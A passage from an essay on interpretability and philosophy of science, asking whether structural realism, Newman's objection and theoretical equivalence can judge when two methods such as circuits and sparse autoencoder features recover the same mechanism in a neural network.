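Korznikov and colleagues did the equivalent with artificial activations, which they generated from 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the best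 kind recovered 43% and the other three 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. Because the autoencoders share this error, the failure of several to find a rare feature is poor evidence that the network lacks it. However, the artificial data had only random directions, and features in a real network may be easier or harder to separate.

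To test circuit-finding methods against a known circuit, researchers have to build the network themselves. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that a protocol for evaluating circuits is valid only if it can tell true circuits from false ones, which nobody can check on ordinary models. Transformers compiled directly from programs have known circuits but unrealistic weights, so *InterpBench* provides semi-synthetic transformers with more realistic ones. Mueller and colleagues followed its example and trained a model to implement a known circuit for indirect object identification, so they could score methods against the true edges instead of a circuit that people had found. Across their whole benchmark, the best circuit-finding methods relied on attribution or on learning which parts to mask. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons for locating the variables of a proposed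 algorithm.

Researchers could also use networks with known circuits to measure how independent two methods are, which is the question philosophers found hardest. They could run both methods on many such networks and count how often both make the same mistake. If each method wrongly includes 30% of the irrelevant edges, two independent methods should both include about 9% of them. If one method instead copied the other 80% of the time and was independent otherwise, both would include about 26%.

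## What structural realism would require

Hacking's two microscopes showed that dense bodies exist without showing what they are. Agreement between interpretability methods can leave the same question open. If one account in terms of heads and another in terms of features both describe a mark that a later step matches, something in the network probably works that way, but we may still not know whether heads, features or neurons are the network's real parts. Structural realism, a philosophical view designed for such situations, holds that successful science gets structure right, meaning the relations among things, even when it is wrong about the things themselves.

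### Light without the ether

The philosopher John Worrall introduced the current version of structural realism in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he wanted to do justice to two opposing arguments. The first, the no-miracles argument, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. The second is that many successful past theories relied on things that don't exist, so today's theories may too.

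Worrall's main example is light. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel explained light as a vibration of the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all space. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later explained it as a wave in the electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the solid. But Fresnel's equations for reflection survived. Suppose that light strikes glass at an angle $i$ and continues inside it at an angle $r$, and that its vibrations are at right angles to the plane containing the rays. The ratio of the reflected amplitude to the incoming amplitude is, apart from its sign,

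$$\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}.$$

When this light hits ordinary glass at 45°, $r$ is about 28° and the ratio is about 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light's energy. In Fresnel's theory the amplitude describes the motion of the ether, and in Maxwell's it describes the strength of a field, but the equation is the same. Worrall called the continuity "one of form or structure, not of content".

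Equations seldom survive so completely. More often the old ones survive as approximations, as when quantum mechanics gives classical results for large numbers of particles. The surviving structure can also be a classification. Chemists once believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. But they correctly grouped burning with breathing and the calcination of metals, and treated smelting as the reverse process. The oxygen theory kept this grouping.

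### Knowing only structure, or there being only structure

In the epistemic form of structural realism, objects have natures of their own, but we can learn from science only how they are related. In the ontic form, which James Ladyman proposed in 1998 and developed with Steven French, relations are at least as basic as objects. The most radical version of this form eliminates individual objects. Critics reply that a relation needs things to relate, so a moderate version keeps the objects but gives them no properties beyond their relations.

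For Ladyman and French, the structure that survives a change of theory includes facts about what would happen in other circumstances. Newton used the tidal effects of gravity to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. General relativity replaced Newton's theory but kept this explanation and its implications for how things could have gone differently.

The epistemic form fits neural networks awkwardly because nothing in a network is hidden from researchers, who can read every weight and activation. But they don't know which units best capture the computation. The closest equivalent is to believe what a description implies about relations while suspending judgement on whether its units are the network's own. On the ontic view, once all the relations are settled, there is no further fact about which units are the network's own.

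Relations inside the network still mark out an MLP's neurons as a privileged basis, so not all units are equal. The ontic view also implies that if two heads are exactly identical, there is no fact about which one belongs to the circuit.

### The argument for a recovered mechanism

Applied to a recovery, the structural realist's argument would run as follows:

1. The first description of the mechanism succeeded.
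2. Some structure in that description was responsible for the success.
3. The second description keeps this structure while changing the units.
4. The structure's survival was neither trivial nor guaranteed by the second method.
5. Therefore we have good reason to believe that the network has this structure.

Many realists count only success at new predictions, since anyone can fit a theory to known results. By that criterion, a high faithfulness score on the prompts used to find a circuit is weak support for the opening premise. The standard account of induction heads did better, because it correctly predicted how one-layer models with altered keys would behave.

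Only part of a description may deserve credit for its success. The philosopher Philip Kitcher wrote that no sensible realist thinks the success of a whole theory justifies its idle parts. Historians struggle to say which parts were idle. Stathis Psillos, for example, argues that the ether was essential to Fresnel's reasoning and that the word referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Interpretability researchers can test this. In one case, Redwood's causal scrubbing supported the induction heads' route through the previous-token head but not the claim that nothing else matters.

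How much of the structure the second description keeps varies a lot between cases. The group-multiplication networks come closest to the case of Fresnel and Maxwell, because a later account implies both teams' observations. Curve detectors keep their relations to one another, but their number changes. Greater-than is a poor case, because its neuron and cross-layer accounts share only a very coarse graph.

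The demand that survival be neither trivial nor guaranteed is the hardest to meet. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's worry that retained structure might be only "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists may carry equations into a new theory for convenience. In interpretability, similar problems arise because transcoders are trained to match outputs and the second Dallas study used ready-made categories. A structure's survival is evidence only if the second method could have failed to find it, which is why Conmy and colleagues' control with scrambled weights is so useful.

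Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion may be too strong. *On Structuralism's Multiple Paths through Spacetime Theories* raises the problem that several structures can fit the same evidence, which would leave structure as uncertain as the objects. For example, two different algorithms fitted the small XOR network perfectly. The conclusion should therefore be only as detailed as the tests can support over rival structures.

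P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender raise the base-rate objection to sweeping arguments for realism and recommend arguing case by case instead. An argument about one circuit is already about a single case, but it still requires an estimate of how often two methods agree on a structure that isn't there.

### Newman's objection

Structural realism was criticized as trivial long before Worrall. In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would mean knowing almost nothing.

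Newman starts by defining two systems as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

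One of Newman's examples is a society of four in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, with no other acquaintances, so its structure is a ring. Any four things, such as an attention head, a neuron, a teapot and the Moon, also form a ring if we define "linked" to hold between the head and the neuron, the neuron and the teapot, the teapot and the Moon, and the Moon and the head. We can define it this way because in Russell's logic any set of pairs (or of larger groups) counts as a relation. Four things make six pairs, which gives 64 possible two-way relations, and three of those are rings.

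If we claim only that *some* relation gives the world a certain pattern, we have claimed nothing except that the world has enough members. Newman also considered the reply that the relation is causal, but Russell couldn't use it. If "causal" just names whatever relation gives the world its pattern, the word adds nothing, and if it means more than that, we know something about the world besides its structure.

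In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman connected this to the Ramsey sentence, a standard way of stating a theory's structural content. It replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that". For induction heads it might read: "There are two things and two relations such that the first thing bears one relation to the second, the second bears the other relation to earlier tokens, and the model repeats what followed last time." If the things and relations can be anything, the sentence is true as long as the theory is consistent, its observable predictions are correct and enough objects exist. Structural realism would then amount only to the claim that the theory predicts well.

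### Newman and the alignment theorem

This version of the objection closely resembles Sutter and colleagues' theorem that unrestricted maps can align almost any network with any algorithm that solves the same task.

| | Newman's objection | Alignment theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | the objects | the network's causal workings |
| Free to choose | the relation among the objects | the variables read from the activations |
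| Condition on size | enough objects | enough room for the algorithm's variables |
| Condition on behaviour | correct observable predictions, in the 1985 version | the network solves the task |
| Other conditions | the theory is consistent | inputs stay distinguishable, and every output is reachable |
| What the match must survive | nothing more | swaps of internal values between inputs |

In both cases, a claim that seemed to be about inner structure requires only the right behaviour and enough objects or internal states. The two cases differ in what we are free to choose. In Newman's argument the objects are fixed and we construct a relation between them, whereas in the theorem we construct the objects and the causal relation is fixed, because the real network continues running after every swap.

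This makes the theorem harder to answer than Newman's objection in one respect. Requiring the relation to be causal rules out the ring made from a teapot and the Moon, but the contrived maps already respect causation. The theorem is weaker in other respects. Its premises can fail for a particular network, while Newman's objection needs hardly any premises. The theorem also proves only that a contrived map exists, and that map can be hard to find, whereas anyone can write down Newman's relation as a list.

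Geiger and colleagues observe that Sutter's team did not explicitly relate the theorem to the older philosophical debate. Geiger's team compares it with the work of Putnam and Searle but doesn't mention Newman, so the comparison with Newman may not have appeared in print.

### Which relations count

The usual reply to Newman is that not every set of pairs should count as a relation. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested in 2006 that structural realists could appeal to natural or causally significant properties. Demopoulos objected that theories can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. Ladyman and Don Ross hold that the problem doesn't arise for ontic structural realism, because it doesn't treat relations as sets of pairs. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what a relation is beyond a set of pairs.

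Newman accepted that a statement about structure is important if it concerns "a given, definite, relation". Neural networks have such a relation, which holds between two activations when changing the first changes the second while everything else follows the network's own rules. Whether it holds doesn't depend on the interpreter's preferences. Russell had no comparable relation for the unperceived world. Newman's objection therefore fails when a description uses heads and neurons.

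The problem partly returns when the units are learned, because the researcher then also chooses which variables the causal arrows connect. Philosophers of computation have suggested allowing only natural variables, much as Melia and Saatsi did for relations. Geiger and colleagues reply that this restriction needs support from outside the interventionist theory of causation. That theory judges an explanation by the control it gives, and contrived variables can give perfect control. A structural realist about networks therefore needs both causal arrows and the limits on maps that the causal-graph criterion already required.

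### What a translation has to preserve

Philosophers of science discuss when two theories have the same content in a separate literature on theoretical equivalence. One influential standard is definitional equivalence, which Clark Glymour brought into this debate in 1970. Two theories meet it if we can define each one's terms using the other's so that, with the definitions added, both have the same consequences. The reports about $y = a + b$ in terms of $(a, b)$ and $(s, d)$ meet this standard. The shorter report that uses only $s$ does not, because we cannot define $a$ and $b$ from $s$ alone.

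Even in physics, whether two formulations are equivalent depends on what one counts as structure. Jill North argued in 2009 that the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics has less structure than the Lagrangian one, and that the two are therefore not equivalent. A similar question arises in the two-unit network. Rewriting $(3, 1)$ as $(2.83, 1.41)$ preserves the output and the squared length, which is 10 in both cases. If we then record $5d$ instead of $d$, the length changes but every prediction stays the same. Whether anything is lost depends on whether the length of an activation vector means something in the network.

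For mechanisms, being able to translate in both directions isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues show this with two circuits for their task with two pairs of objects. One is the two-step algorithm described earlier, which judges each pair ($B_1$ and $B_2$) and compares the judgements. The other computes $D_1$, which also says whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, which gets the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It then outputs $D_2$ and ignores $D_1$. The translation is

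$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \text{whether } D_1 \text{ equals } D_2.$$

The values in either circuit determine those in the other. But suppose the first pair matches. Setting $B_1$ to "false" then flips the output of the comparing circuit, while setting $D_1$ to "false" in the second circuit does nothing. To imitate the change, we have to replace the function that computes $D_2$. By Geiger and colleagues' minimal standard, the second circuit still implements the first.

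A translation between two descriptions of the same mechanism should therefore also preserve which parts can be set separately, at the level of detail the claim is about. Both circuits fit the description "two internal values together determine the answer", but only one fits the more detailed description "the network evaluates each pair and then compares the results", even though the translation between them is perfect.

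### The criteria each view needs

Worrall described the continuity between Fresnel and Maxwell as much more than shared empirical content and rather less than a shared mechanism in full. For neural networks, that puts structural realism between the demand for matching outputs and the demand for matching components:

| View | Same components | Same functional role | Same causal graph | Same effects of interventions |
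|---|---|---|---|---|
| only prediction matters | no | for the whole mechanism | no | no |
| epistemic structural realism | no | for the whole and for parts or groups of parts | yes, with limited maps | yes, as evidence for the graph |
| ontic structural realism | no | for the whole and for parts or groups of parts | yes, with limited maps | yes, because these effects are part of the structure |
| realism about features | yes, after translation | yes | yes | yes |

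Structural realism would not require the two methods to find the same components, because it is meant to allow components to change between theories. Requiring the same components would be like rejecting Fresnel's equations because Maxwell's theory has no elastic solid. But shared input-output behaviour would not be enough, since someone who believes only in a theory's predictions already accepts that much.

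The two forms differ most over interventions. On the epistemic form, an experiment that moves the Texas variable gives evidence about an arrow, whereas on the ontic form, the arrow consists of facts about what would happen if someone moved that variable. Two descriptions that disagree about an intervention neither team has tried would therefore disagree about the structure, so a match on each description's own tests is not enough, and the ontic form also requires the cross-description test.

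### Two methods are not two successive theories

One could object that none of this applies to interpretability, because Worrall's argument depends on one theory replacing another, keeping its structure but discarding its objects. Learned features don't replace attention heads the way the electromagnetic field replaced the elastic solid. Heads exist, and no later discovery will show that they don't.

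The objection is right that heads and neurons exist. It is less convincing about their importance, since researchers' views on the right units have changed over time. Researchers explained curve detection with neurons in 2020, many had turned to learned features by 2023, and some argued for neurons again in 2026. Someone who believed in the favoured units each time would have changed their view twice, while the claim that curve detectors together cover the orientations only needed to be extended.

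David Glick has argued that the structural realist's answer to theory change also works for theories that people hold at the same time. Simultaneous descriptions have the advantage that researchers can change the network and check both descriptions against the result as often as they like. But a new interpretability method can become popular without explaining anything better than the old one did, whereas Maxwell's theory had to match Fresnel's success with light and also explain electricity and magnetism. Surviving a change of method is therefore weaker evidence than surviving a change of theory, unless researchers test the survival directly.

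### Where a mechanism ends

Structural realists assume that there is a definite structure to find. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that where one mechanism ends and another begins depends partly on what people want to explain. Whether two mechanisms are of the same kind also depends partly on this, because we can group them together by considering fewer details or separate them by considering more.

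Which components belong in the indirect-object circuit depends on the question being asked, and the network doesn't determine which question to ask. Someone asking what produces the preference for "Mary" might leave out the negative name movers, while someone asking about the full list of probabilities has to include them.

A structural realist can accept that our interests select the behaviour and the level of detail, because once we have selected them, whether one part affects another is not up to us. But the realist must then also accept that "these methods found the same mechanism" has no definite truth value unless we state the behaviour and the level of detail.

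Pragmatists go further and judge an explanation by its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. On that view, a coarse graph and a fine one could both be good, and there would be no point in asking which has the true structure. Such attitudes may be common in machine learning. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers by their implicit philosophy. Three treated structure as something that people and training procedures construct, and none was structural realist. But five papers classified by one person are very little evidence, and none is about circuits.

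Ladyman and Ross offer a middle position based on Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. Roughly, a pattern is real if it gives a simpler description that supports predictions and explanations. A wave is real to a surfer in this sense, although it is short-lived and has no sharp edges. Heads and features could both be real patterns in one network, each useful at its own scale. This pluralism is stricter than pragmatism because a pattern that fails on new cases doesn't count as real, however convenient it is.

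### Belief in the features themselves

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger position: they think we should be realists about features, and they require the entities in a mechanistic explanation to be real. One of their examples is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle into it. This describes a chain of causes but fails their test because there is no ether. A structural realist would keep the part about the bottle and ask what actually pushed it.

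Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument twice to defend their view. First, trained networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. So there is a computation over representations to find. Second, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations carry information that the network uses and can get wrong, it would be another miracle for the explanation not to be close to the network's own computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take that computation to be unique.

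The layer-by-layer requirement is a strength because it excludes explanations that only get the outputs right. The weak point is uniqueness, since Arora and colleagues found that, for verb agreement, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. If success justified belief in the units, it would justify belief in both sets. A realist about features could accept both, since a direction in activation space exists as surely as a neuron does. But then calling a feature real would no longer imply that the network computes with it, which was the interesting part of the claim.

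Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders are a more direct problem. Edits made with them changed a model's behaviour about as precisely as edits made with fully trained ones, which suggests, though not decisively, that successful edits need not be a miracle even when the units are poor. This result doesn't help structural realists much either, because the baselines tested single features, and nobody has shown that the arrows *between* trained features would do better against the same control.
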